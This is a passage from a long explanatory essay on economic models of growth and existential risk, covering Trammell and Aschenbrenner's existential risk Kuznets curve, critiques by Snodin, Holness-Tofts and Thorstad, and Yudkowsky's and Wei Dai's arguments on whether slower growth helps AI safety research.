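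About 25 years later, the hazard rate has reached 0.18 percent, and the future is worth about 280 times a year's consumption. The same calculation now gives a benefit of 1 percent for a cost of 1 percent, so the planner begins to act. Growing danger accounts for more of this change than growing wealth, because the hazard rate rises by two-thirds over those 25 years, while the value of the future relative to consumption rises by a third.

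There is only one such date. Setting x to 1 in the planner's rule and rearranging gives

A^−(α+γ−1) = δ̄ × β × v.

As technology advances, the left-hand side falls and the right-hand side rises, because a richer society can always match a poorer one's safety while consuming more. The two sides can therefore cross only once.

### The hazard rate after people start paying

The table follows the simulation from the present. It is easiest to read the columns for consumption as multiples of what people consume today.

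| Years from now | Possible consumption | Share people keep | Actual consumption | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 54% | 2.4 | 0.14% |
| 125 | 12 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 8% | 7.6 | 0.07% |
| 325 | 665 | 2.5% | 17 | 0.045% |

After 125 years, people give up 71 percent of what they could consume. But they are still three and a half times as rich as people are today, which makes such a large sacrifice easier to believe.

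The long-run rates follow from the planner's rule. With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit, so v eventually stops growing. After that, the rule keeps δ proportional to C^(1−γ). With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate then falls half as fast as consumption grows. Combining this with the formula for δ gives

growth of consumption = g × (β − α) / (β + γ − 1) = 0.8 percent a year,

fall in the hazard rate = g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) = 0.4 percent a year.

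The time of perils in this simulation is very long because a hazard that falls by 0.4 percent a year takes about 173 years to halve. The hazard rate takes 125 years to return to its present level, and more than half of the cumulative risk of 0.43 comes after that. The 65 percent chance of survival depends mostly on people continuing to make very large sacrifices for centuries.

### Where the idea comes from

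The economist Nancy Stokey used almost the same mathematics for pollution in "Are There Limits to Growth?" (1998). Her planner also gives up some possible output to reduce pollution. While people are poor, output matters more to them, so pollution grows with the economy. Once they are rich enough, the planner starts to clean up, and pollution falls while the economy keeps growing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the damage from pollution with the hazard rate. A country can end up with clean air even after fifty years of filthy air, but a civilisation has to survive every year of the curve. Its chances therefore depend on how high the hazard rate gets and how quickly it falls, as well as on whether it falls at all.

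In their model, as in Stokey's, safety efforts start too suddenly to be realistic. Real societies have already begun making such efforts, up from essentially none three hundred years ago. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

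The start is sudden because the first dollar spent on safety has only a limited effect in their formula. It is gradual in a variant that makes the very first sacrifices extremely effective. The hazard rate still rises at first in this variant, because those sacrifices are too small to offset new dangers, and then falls at the same long-run rate as before.

In another variant, each dangerous activity has several independent safeguards, and each extra safeguard reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. This makes safety cheaper, so with the simulation's values for growth and γ, the hazard rate eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent.

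The curve does not appear under every formula. For example, if α and β are both 1, the probability of long-run survival is zero even with exponential growth. In other cases, the planner eventually stops consumption from growing and uses all further technological progress for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that calls to end growth could be compatible with their model in this sense, although technology continues to advance.

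### Why survival requires γ above 1

The planner's rule, C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v, also shows why γ decides whether long-run survival is possible.

If γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while v approaches a fixed limit, so the hazard rate must also shrink. If technology grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, so cumulative risk is finite.

If γ is exactly 1, the left-hand side stays at 1 and v grows linearly. The hazard rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever. With the simulation's other values, the hazard rate approaches 1/t exactly, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time eventually divides the chance of having survived by ten.

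If γ is below 1, utility has no upper limit. The future becomes more valuable as people get richer, but so does a given percentage increase in consumption, and in the long run both grow at the same rate. The planner has no reason to keep lowering the hazard rate, which settles at

δ\* = (ρ − ρ̲)(1 − γ) / (β + γ − 1), where ρ̲ = g(β − α)(1 − γ) / β.

With γ at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, ρ̲ is 0.5 percent and δ\* is also 0.5 percent a year. A civilisation facing that hazard can expect to last about 200 years, compared with 1,000 if it had stopped at a hazard of 0.1 percent. In this case, faster growth brings the more dangerous future forward and can shorten civilisation's expected life, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. People here value extra wealth so much that they knowingly accept the risk, so the planner isn't making a mistake by the model's standards.

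The threshold at 1 is less sharp than it looks. The next table shows what happens if a hazard of 0.1 percent a year starts to fall at its long-run rate, with α at 1, β at 2 and growth at 2 percent.

| γ | Yearly growth of consumption | Yearly fall in the hazard rate | Cumulative risk still to come | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.25 | 78% |
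| 2 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.15 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.10 | 90% |

If γ were 1.01, cumulative risk would be about 10, and the chance of survival would be positive but less than 1 in 20,000. The argument is therefore reassuring only if γ is well above 1.

### What economists know about γ

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. They cite Robert Hall (1988), Deborah Lucas (1994) and Raj Chetty (2006) as evidence that γ is above 1, and say that estimates of 2 or less are standard.

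These economists studied different behaviour. Hall found that people hardly postpone consumption when interest rates rise, which suggests a γ far above 1. Lucas studied why shares have paid so much more than safe investments, which is hard to explain unless γ is high. Chetty used data on how much people work when their wages change, and found an average γ of about 1. He argued that values above 2 do not fit the evidence, so his result better supports an upper limit on γ than a value above the threshold.

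The evidence makes a γ above 1 plausible, but it comes from how much people with ordinary incomes choose to save, invest or work. In the model, γ must stay above 1 for people who are ten or a hundred times as rich. If future wealth could buy very long lives, or something else much better than more of today's goods, its value might not level off the way a γ of 1.5 implies.

A very high γ makes the hazard rate fall faster in this model, but it also makes people respond less to faster research when the danger comes from discovery itself. The case for growth holds up best when γ is between about 1.5 and 2, where it does reasonably well against both kinds of risk.

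### What a ten-year leap would achieve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what a ten-year leap in technology would do for survival in their simulation. Taking the present hazard as 0.1 percent and letting it grow with technology at 2 percent a year, the change in cumulative risk is

−0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 = −0.011.

This multiplies the survival probability by 1.011, which raises it from about 65 percent to 65.7.

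An extra 0.7 percentage points of survival probability is worth a great deal if the future is very long, but it is a small gain from an enormous change. The leap would raise the world's possible consumption by 22 percent overnight, which no policy could do. A more realistic programme might raise growth from 2 to 2.2 percent a year for a century, which would also put the world ten years ahead. It would reduce cumulative risk by about 0.014, slightly more than the leap would, because it would save time near the peak of the hazard curve. This would raise the survival probability by about one percentage point.

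Direct spending on safety may be a much cheaper way to reduce risk than the ten-year leap. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk for about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption. The ten-year leap removes a whole decade's risk but requires 22 percent more output.

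The same estimate implies that β is about 87, at least for the first sacrifices, whereas the simulation uses 2. If β were 87 throughout, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5 percent of consumption rather than waiting another 25 years, and the hazard rate would be about 0.005 percent a year instead of 0.11 percent. So either the cheap measures run out quickly, or governments are spending far too little. Shulman and Thornley believe governments are spending too little, which would be a problem for a model that assumes the best policy.

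### How expected growth affects safety today

When a planner sets policy, faster growth lowers risk both by shortening the time spent at each level of technology and by making policy stricter. People who expect faster growth have more to lose, so the planner tightens policy before the extra wealth arrives. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this as a drop in the hazard rate at each level of technology during an acceleration.

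The anticipation effect is limited because, with the simulation's parameter values, v can never exceed 100 and is already about 73 when sacrifices begin. Even if people at that point expected boundless wealth and perfect safety almost at once, v would rise by only 38 percent. The planner would then cut consumption by about 12 percent, which would lower the hazard rate by about 23 percent. Before sacrifices begin, the expectation affects the hazard rate only if it is strong enough to make them start earlier, and they could start at most about eleven years earlier.

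A temporary rise in the level of technology reduces risk only if it comes after people have begun making sacrifices for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, if technology is 10 percent higher than usual for one year before that point, the hazard rate that year is also 10 percent higher, because people adopt the new technology without extra precautions. If the rise comes after that point, people spend so much of the extra wealth on safety that the hazard rate is about 2 percent lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place the present before that point, so their simulation does not support a short boom that leaves later technology unchanged.

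### A richer society or a more patient one

People who worry about the distant future often argue that governments should discount it less. Stern and the economist William Nordhaus disagreed about this over climate change, where the discount rate largely determines how much it is worth paying now. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, greater wealth, like a lower discount rate, makes a planner willing to give up more for safety.

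They describe the two effects as comparable in scale, but with the values in their own simulation patience is much more powerful. Late in the simulation, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard rate by 13 percent, whereas halving the discount rate lowers it by 43 percent. Society would have to become sixteen times as rich to get the same reduction from wealth. The two effects are equal only when

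γ = 2 + α / (β − α),

which is 3 in this case. Above that value, wealth has the larger effect.

Doubling the level of technology today, equivalent to jumping ahead 35 years, would raise the probability of survival from 65 to about 69 percent. Halving the discount rate from 2 percent to 1 would raise it to about 78 percent, because the planner would start making sacrifices about three years from now instead of 25. Persuading governments to care more about the future may be no easier than making the world richer, but a given proportional change in the discount rate improves the chance of survival more than the same change in technology.

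### Growth that depends on strict regulation

In this model, growth makes people willing to pay for safety, but wealth makes them safer only when they give some of it up and someone puts safety measures in place. The business blog 2PM's summary, that "growth builds its own seatbelts", is less accurate because it leaves out these steps.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing severe regulation sooner. They contrast their view with the investor Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which might be read as saying that x should never be far below one. Their model does not support the claim that faster growth with permanently light regulation is safe.

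The wealth effect can also support a different policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) observes that in standard economic models, societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth as they get richer, and that this seems consistent with the data. It concludes that, other things being equal, safety deserves more consideration than faster growth. This is a reasonable conclusion for a society that is already rich. The planner's rule sets how much a society should give up for safety at its present level of wealth, so a society that gives up less than this can start giving up more now, without waiting to become richer.

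Growiec and Prettner accept that a Kuznets curve could reduce extinction risk, but add that a lack of coordination might prevent this. The model has a single planner, so it cannot show how likely a lack of coordination is to prevent the reduction.

### How slow is too slow

Stagnation rules out long-run survival in this model too. Even growth that continues forever can be too slow for survival, because people become rich too gradually for the hazard rate to fall fast enough.

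Suppose technology grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially. Its growth rate is then k/t, which shrinks over time. The hazard rate eventually falls at (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) times the growth rate of technology, which is a fifth of it in the simulation. It therefore falls in proportion to t to the power −k/5. Cumulative risk is finite only if that power is steeper than −1, so k has to be greater than 5. In general, survival requires

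k > (β + γ − 1) / [(β − α)(γ − 1)].

The denominator printed in the December 2024 paper, α − β, has the wrong sign and would make the threshold negative. It should be β − α.

With k at 5, technology rises 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles, which still allows growth to slow a great deal. Starting from 2 percent a year, growth could fall to 1 percent after 250 years and to half a percent after 750, as long as it stayed slightly above this path. The percentage growth rate can even approach zero. A gradual slowdown is therefore compatible with long-run survival, so this result is a weaker argument for rapid growth than its name might suggest.

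The threshold for k is lower if safety is cheaper or γ is higher. It is about 2 if β is 87, or if γ is 3 and β is still 2.

Jones's work on ideas gives some sense of whether growth might fall below the threshold. In his equation, if research effort stays constant, technology eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/θ), where θ is again how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If θ is 3, k is only a third, far too low for survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. For k to exceed 5, either θ would have to be below 0.2 or research effort would have to keep growing, through more researchers or more machines that do research.

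## Directing research to safety, and objections to the growth argument

In the later model, technology advances at a fixed rate and nobody chooses which inventions come next. The planner decides only how much consumption to give up. Aschenbrenner's earlier model, drafted in September 2019 and revised as a working paper in 2020, also included the direction of research. Scientists in this model can look for better products or better protection. Under some conditions, growth makes the world so dangerous that no policy can save it.

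### Two kinds of output

People in this model do one of four jobs. Workers make either consumption goods or safety goods, such as pollution controls, secure laboratories and locks that prevent the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. Scientists look for ideas that make one of these two groups of workers more productive. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires more and more scientists, and economic growth ultimately comes from population growth. If the population grows at rate n, output per worker eventually grows at R × n, where R measures how much research raises productivity.

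The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. One percent more consumption raises the hazard rate by ε (epsilon) percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by β percent. (In the later model, β measures the effect of giving up consumption instead.)

Aschenbrenner uses totals rather than per-person amounts because climate change depends on total emissions and a nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads. A larger economy can therefore be more dangerous even if it devotes the same share of its effort to safety. Doubling both consumption and safety output multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(ε−β). He calls ε − β the scale effect. With his illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 7 percent.

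### When safety can keep up

If society always devotes the same share of people to safety, consumption and safety output both grow at (1 + R)n, so the hazard rate grows at (ε − β)(1 + R)n. The hazard rate then falls toward zero if ε is below β and rises without limit if ε is above β.

Society can do better by moving people into safety work. The most it can do without making anyone poorer is to hold consumption per person constant. As productivity rises, fewer workers can produce that consumption, and nearly everyone else can work on safety. Total consumption still grows at n, because there are more people to provide for, while safety output grows at (1 + R)n. The hazard rate then grows at

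εn − β(1 + R)n,

which is negative only if ε is less than β(1 + R).

| Strength of the danger from consumption | Fixed share for safety | Best policy, γ above 1 | Best policy, γ of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε between β and β(1 + R) | Hazard rises without limit | Hazard can rise at first, then falls to zero | Hazard settles above zero |
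| ε above β(1 + R) | Hazard rises without limit | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

The existential risk Kuznets curve belongs to the middle row. With γ above 1, the planner responds to growing wealth by moving workers and scientists into safety. In the long run, the hazard rate falls as fast as the value of life relative to consumption rises, at γ − 1 times the growth of consumption per person. Combining this with the hazard formula gives

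growth of consumption per person = n × [β(1 + R) − ε] / (γ + ε − 1).

The expression in square brackets is the margin by which safety can outpace danger. If it is zero, consumption per person stops growing and long-run survival is impossible. If ε and β take Aschenbrenner's values, γ is 1.5, R is 1 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, consumption per person grows by 0.22 percent a year and the hazard rate falls by 0.11 percent a year. If the share devoted to safety were fixed, the hazard rate would instead rise by 0.2 percent a year.

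### Which case describes the real world

Aschenbrenner argues that ε is probably above β. The economy and the danger have both grown enormously over the past century, while the share of effort devoted to safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. Under his formula, the danger could have grown despite a rising share of effort on safety only if ε exceeds β. He acknowledges finding no good data on safety spending. The formula also fits this history awkwardly, since it gives a society with no safety output an infinite hazard rate.

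He cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for R, and adds that more recent research points towards the lower end. Catastrophe is then certain if ε is more than 1.5 times β when R is 0.5, or more than three times β when R is 2. In his simulation, ε is 1.33 times β. That is below both thresholds, but close to the one that applies if research pays off poorly.

He calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside. One of his reasons is that no intervention could then make long-run survival possible, so people who care about the distant future should act as if survival were achievable. That may be sensible advice, but it is not evidence that survival is achievable.

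### Faster growth, slower growth and a temporary boom

Aschenbrenner sets the discount rate in his simulation at 2 percent and chooses the other values so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year. In the model, about 95 percent of workers make consumption goods, and a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption. He presents the result as an illustration because most of the inputs are unknown.

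The hazard rate keeps rising long after the present, and the whole curve spans many centuries. The probability of long-run survival is 19.3 percent, compared with 65 percent in the later simulation. Both simulations start from nearly the same hazard rate today, and the difference comes from their assumptions about the next thousand years.

He then doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent for thirty years, which leaves the population about a third larger. The hazard rate is higher at first, and someone looking at the evidence hundreds of years later would still conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people sooner become rich enough to care about safety, and the probability of survival rises to 20.8 percent.

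Aschenbrenner says that slower growth has the reverse effect, and warns that even "short-term stagnation", meaning a temporary halt or slowdown, could dramatically reduce the chance of survival. He does not quantify this. If thirty years without population growth did as much harm as thirty years of doubled growth did good, the chance of survival would fall from 19.3 to about 18 percent. That would be a serious loss, but "dramatically" seems too strong.

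The harm also depends on growth never catching up. In another run, population growth doubles for forty years and then stops for forty, which leaves the population where it would have been anyway. The boom lowers the probability of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds danger without making later generations richer. Aschenbrenner finds that a slump followed by a full recovery slightly raises the probability of survival. His simulation is therefore a poor argument against a pause if growth fully catches up afterwards.

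### How far the model should change anyone's mind

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts examined the draft in a series of posts, with advice from Trammell. They concluded that the draft should only slightly shift the views of someone who was previously undecided.

They thought several common objections were weak. Adding capital, or replacing people who live forever with a series of generations, would probably not change the main results. They also did not find it absurd that almost everyone would eventually work on safety, since a rich society with very dangerous products might need most of its people to monitor those products. Consumption per person could still grow, because the few remaining producers would be so productive.

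They were also not convinced that danger depends on how fast production grows. They argued that if AI spending rose tenfold but 80 percent of the new money went to checking that systems behaved as intended, the faster growth might not add risk. This argument holds only where checking can happen at the same time as development.

Their strongest criticism is that the hazard formula assumes ε and β never change, whereas the real hazard depends on which technologies people develop, in what order, and how well institutions handle them. Suppose today's safety technology is weak, so that ε is far above β, but later inventions make safety work much more effective. Someone who measured both numbers perfectly today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. The reverse mistake is possible if safety work is effective now but future dangers are harder to control.

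People could also change what they consume. A society that banned its most dangerous products and kept the harmless ones might live well at much lower risk, in effect reducing ε. Snodin and Holness-Tofts therefore suspect that the hopeless case and the decisive role of the scale effect may be artifacts of the formula. They have slightly more confidence, though still not much, in the finding that a lasting acceleration reduces risk.

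They consider four conclusions robust. First, richer people should be willing to spend more on protecting their future. Second, adjusting the share of effort devoted to safety over time can make a large difference to existential risk. Third, someone who thinks that growth is inevitable, and that it either always raises risk or always lowers it, might as well speed it up, because in the first case catastrophe is coming anyway. Fourth, the time of perils hypothesis does not require a long list of speculative claims about particular technologies. The hypothesis is therefore coherent and could follow from ordinary economic behaviour, but its probability still depends on the disputed assumptions.

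### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives a different reason to ask whether the danger will end. He shows that high existential risk can weaken the case that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, although many people cite high risk in support of that case. If the risk stays high, a civilisation saved from one danger will probably soon fall to another.

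Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, and some action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If later risk never falls, the action is worth only a tenth of a century. If the risk instead drops to 0.1 percent a century after two dangerous centuries, the action is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the action is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity is unlikely to survive that long anyway. Thorstad's opponents therefore need the dangerous period to be short as well as temporary.

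An existential risk Kuznets curve might not satisfy them, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the hazard rate takes nearly 1,300 years to fall to 0.1 percent a century.

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but objects that it ties danger to consumption. That suits climate change, since people who consume more usually cause more emissions, but it suits AI and engineered pathogens much less well. Their danger comes mainly from what people know how to make, so a society could stop getting richer without becoming any safer. He adds that the results for consumption may not hold if technology replaces consumption in the hazard formula, because technology is an input to production in both sectors.

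One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the draft, defends the original choice, arguing that understanding synthetic biology harms nobody until laboratories use it to produce large numbers of exotic organisms. The participant accepts that AI may be different, because once people can build a sufficiently dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

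Safety research can also create danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. Adding workers can't stop a large asteroid with today's tools, so protection requires new research. But a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord and others think this makes the research a bad idea.

### What the later model still assumes

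Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model removes the feature that Thorstad criticised most by making the hazard rate depend directly on the level of technology. The best policy can still produce a Kuznets curve in this model, which answers the claim that the curve appears only if consumption causes the danger.

It does not answer the worry behind that claim, that some dangers may not respond to spending or restraint. In the later formula, the share of consumption that people keep multiplies the entire hazard rate, so they can bring the danger from any technology as close to zero as they like by giving up enough consumption. Together with the assumption that β exceeds α, this means that a rich society can always make itself safe by consuming less.

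A small exception reverses the result. Suppose that no policy can affect 1 percent of today's hazard in the simulation, perhaps because a few people can make a pathogen at home without anyone noticing. This part starts at only 0.0011 percent a year, but if it grows in proportion to technology, it overtakes the controllable part after a little over two centuries. By about year 375, it alone has added 1 to cumulative risk, and long-run survival is impossible. If it stayed constant, adding as much would take about 90,000 years.

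Thorstad's other doubt, whether governments would choose the best policy, applies equally to both models. Safety is a global public good. Every country benefits from it whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let others pay. Aschenbrenner accepts that real policy is unlikely to be optimal, but hopes that the best policy is a rough guide to what institutions will eventually aim for. In a reply to Snodin and Holness-Tofts's critique, Shulman argued that assuming a single world planner removes nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, which exist because countries fear each other.

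Thorstad estimates that uniting the world's countries would raise the importance they attach to existential risk by at most a factor of twenty, which he considers far too little to end the time of perils. In the later simulation, though, a factor of twenty makes a large difference. If twenty equal countries each count only the benefit to their own people, and a sacrifice by one reduces the hazard by a twentieth as much as the same sacrifice by all, a rough calculation puts their first sacrifices about 135 years from now instead of 25. The hazard rate then peaks at about 1.6 percent a year. The countries eventually make themselves safer, but their probability of survival falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent.

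### Can growth make survival impossible?

Both models rely on γ being above 1 and on governments turning wealth into safety. In both, a lasting acceleration can raise the hazard rate at first and still improve the chance of long-run survival. They differ in what happens when protection is too weak.

In Aschenbrenner's model, the hopeless case arises because every new person needs consumption goods, which add to the danger. With a constant population and steadily rising productivity, fewer workers could produce the same consumption while the rest produced more safety, and the hazard rate would fall as long as safety output had any effect. Snodin and Holness-Tofts report that Trammell reached a similar result in an early version of his own model, provided γ was not too small. Ending population growth would not be enough, because in Aschenbrenner's model ideas keep coming at a steady rate only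 if the population grows. Machines that did research could supply the ideas without needing consumption goods, although they might bring new dangers.

The later model has no growing population, but growth could still overwhelm safety if α were greater than β. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft includes a hopeless world as a possible result, whereas the later paper excludes it by assuming that safety is affordable. That assumption is partly why the later model is more favourable to growth.

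Stopping growth would not secure long-run survival in a hopeless world either, since the hazard rate would stay where it was, but it could delay catastrophe. Suppose ε is 0.6, β is 0.3, R is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Even with nearly everyone working on safety and no growth in consumption per person, the hazard rate would rise by 0.15 percent a year. If the hazard rate started at 0.1 percent, cumulative risk would reach 1 after about 610 years, or after about 380 years if society kept a fixed share of people in safety work. If growth stopped and the hazard rate stayed at 0.1 percent, cumulative risk would take a thousand years to reach 1.

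A reader in the forum discussion asked whether such differences should matter, since people may care how long civilisation lasts even if it cannot last forever. Aschenbrenner replied that he wanted to think more about those cases, and that humanity might need to survive only until its pattern of growth changed. If that is the goal, an extra four hundred years could be worth more than faster growth.

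## When safety does not keep pace with technology

The growth argument assumes that protection keeps up with technology, either because protective inventions arrive along with dangerous ones or because richer people pay for more safety. But some protection may take a fixed number of years. If governments need thirty years to agree on a treaty however fast laboratories work, faster progress makes the dangerous inventions arrive sooner but not the treaty. That would make the case for slowing down much stronger than it is in any model discussed so far.

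### Safety that improves by date

Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a counterexample of this kind to their own argument. The hazard rate is

δ = A × x, where x = 1 / (1 + t)².

Elsewhere in the paper, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. Here it represents policies and tools that become more effective over time, and a lower x means more safety. Accelerating technology does not improve these policies and tools, and every advance in A adds danger.

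If A grows as (1 + t) to the power k, the hazard rate follows (1 + t) to the power k − 2. Cumulative risk is then 1 / (1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that raising k from below 1 to above 1 therefore reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. The table shows three cases, with time measured in thousands of years so that the hazard rate starts at Stern's 0.1 percent a year.

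| Technology, A | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 61% | 40% | 37% |
| Grows like (1 + t)^0.5 | 2 | 56% | 25% | 14% |
| Grows like (1 + t)^1.5 | Infinite | 44% | 1% | 0 |

The hazard rate falls every year in all three rows. People on the fastest path would see the world becoming steadily safer, but the hazard rate would not fall quickly enough.

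Speed no longer helps because the danger at a given level of technology now depends on when a society reaches it. The society in the middle row reaches A = 10 after 99,000 years, and the one in the bottom row after about 3,600. The faster society passes through that level 65 times as quickly, but its protection is 464 times weaker, so it takes on about seven times as much risk there.

The top row describes a society whose technology has stopped for good, and it is the safest of the three. This result depends on protection improving forever without new technology, which is hard to believe because vaccines, sensors and secure computers are technologies too. If progress in A improved protection by more than it added danger, the ranking would reverse and the fastest path would be the safest. The counterexample is more convincing over a few decades, when laws and habits might improve with the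 tools people already have.

### What a delay does

Whether a delay reduces risk depends on what starts the dangerous period and what ends it. Suppose the period would normally begin in 20 years and last for 50, with a 0.2 percent risk of existential catastrophe each year and no risk before or after. Suppose also that technological progress stops for ten years, either before the period begins or in the middle of it.

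| What starts the danger | What ends it | Cumulative risk, no delay | Ten-year delay before | Ten-year delay inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology | A technology | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A technology | A date | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| A date | A technology | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A date | A date | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A delay lowers risk only in the second row, and only if it comes before the danger starts. For example, a new way of making pathogens might stay dangerous until governments finish an inspection system, which they will do in 70 years at any pace of technology. If the method arrives in 30 years instead of 20, the world is exposed for 40 years instead of 50. A delay after the method arrives doesn't shorten the exposure, because governments still finish the inspection system on the same date.

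The third row shows the opposite case. Hostility between nuclear powers might grow for political reasons and remain dangerous until somebody invents a reliable defence. Delaying that defence by ten years would then add ten years of danger.

Existing hazards reduce the benefit of early delays. If the world already faces a 0.1 percent existential risk each year before the new danger arrives, the delay in the second row replaces ten years at 0.2 percent with ten years at 0.1 percent, so the gain falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

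Protection usually improves gradually rather than arriving on a single date. In the earlier example of a ten-year halt with a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the halt reduced overall risk if the later danger became more than 2.3 percent smaller, so protection would have to improve by only about 0.23 percent a year. Some kinds of safety have improved much faster. In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about fifty in fifty years, or between 7 and 8 percent a year.

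Aviation is a very favourable example, though. Engineers learned from crashes, which were frequent and left the rest of the world intact, and their technology improved each decade. Efforts to protect against extinction during a halt in technology would have neither advantage. Safety improvements count in favour of a delay only if they would not have happened by the same level of technology without it.

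Nielsen gives a reason to expect some improvement of this kind. Societies often coordinate a response to new threats, but only as fast as their institutions can act. He worries that very capable AI could discover threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while institutions changed no faster than before. He also expects major AI disasters to make politicians accept measures that now look unrealistic. If so, institutions act partly in reaction to disasters, and a delay without disasters might not make them respond any sooner.

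### Research that has to be done in sequence

Technical safety research may also need time. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth improves a world's chance of building "friendly AI", by which he meant very capable AI that benefits humanity. He expected the future to depend on whether friendly or unfriendly AI came first. He still believed, as he had growing up, that economic growth would be one of the best things that could happen to people in a future of steady technological progress.

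He thought the main obstacle to friendly AI was that it required deep research, including a theory of how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals, in which each insight would depend on earlier ones. Unfriendly AI could be built from many separate pieces that different teams developed at the same time, and it would also gain more from raw computing power. Doubling the number of researchers and computers would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He preferred a world where unfriendly AI would arrive in 2055 to one where it would arrive in 2035.

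Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a well-meaning person with a chance to raise growth should take it. He did not propose sabotaging the economy, since one person's efforts would have very little effect and many ways of slowing growth are risky. He also anticipated the reply that growth provides more money and talent for safety. Growth also provides them for AI research in general, most of which he thought brought unfriendly AI closer.

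A simple formula shows what his argument requires. Suppose growth doubles the effort going into both kinds of research. Dangerous AI then arrives in half the time. Safety research speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, where λ (lambda) is 1 if researchers can divide the work perfectly and 0 if extra researchers don't help at all. The amount of safety work completed before dangerous AI arrives therefore changes by a factor of 2^(λ−1).

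| λ | Safety work completed in time, compared with slower growth | Increase in safety's share of effort needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | None |
| 0.75 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | No increase is enough |

Growth could still help if it made people devote a larger share of research to safety. With λ at 0.5, that share would have to double. Nobody has measured λ, and it probably differs between kinds of work. Yudkowsky had mathematical theory in mind. Much of the safety research since then consists of experiments on existing AI systems. Many teams can run these experiments at once, and they need a lot of computing power. Work that requires seeing how an AI behaves over years of use would have a much lower λ.

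Wei Dai, replying to Yudkowsky, made a different argument that holds even if safety research can be split perfectly among researchers. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000. The world currently puts 10 units a year into unfriendly AI and 1 into friendly AI. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35.

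In either case, the world has by then completed 100 units of safety work, a twentieth of what it needs. Slower growth by itself therefore achieves nothing. Dai argues that a longer wait leaves more time for something to change the odds, such as a large shift of effort towards safety. If the chance of such a change is 1 percent a year (a made-up figure), it is about 63 percent over 100 years of slow growth and 30 percent over 35 years of fast growth. Dai accepts that faster growth might make a change more likely in any given year, but doubts that this would make up for the shorter wait. To do so in this example, faster growth would have to make the change almost three times as likely each year.

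### Whether growth supplies what safety lacks

Extra time helps only if people use it to work on safety. A society that spends heavily on safety might solve a problem in a few years that a society spending nothing would not solve with an extra decade. Those who favour growth can therefore argue that safety depends on resources, attention and good decisions, all of which prosperity tends to provide.

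*On progress and prosperity*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014), describes a common argument that further progress will probably be very valuable because past technological, economic and social progress went together with large gains. Christiano had heard this argument from academics, engineers, philanthropists and friends. But the historical record is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody could have written it if progress had already destroyed civilisation.

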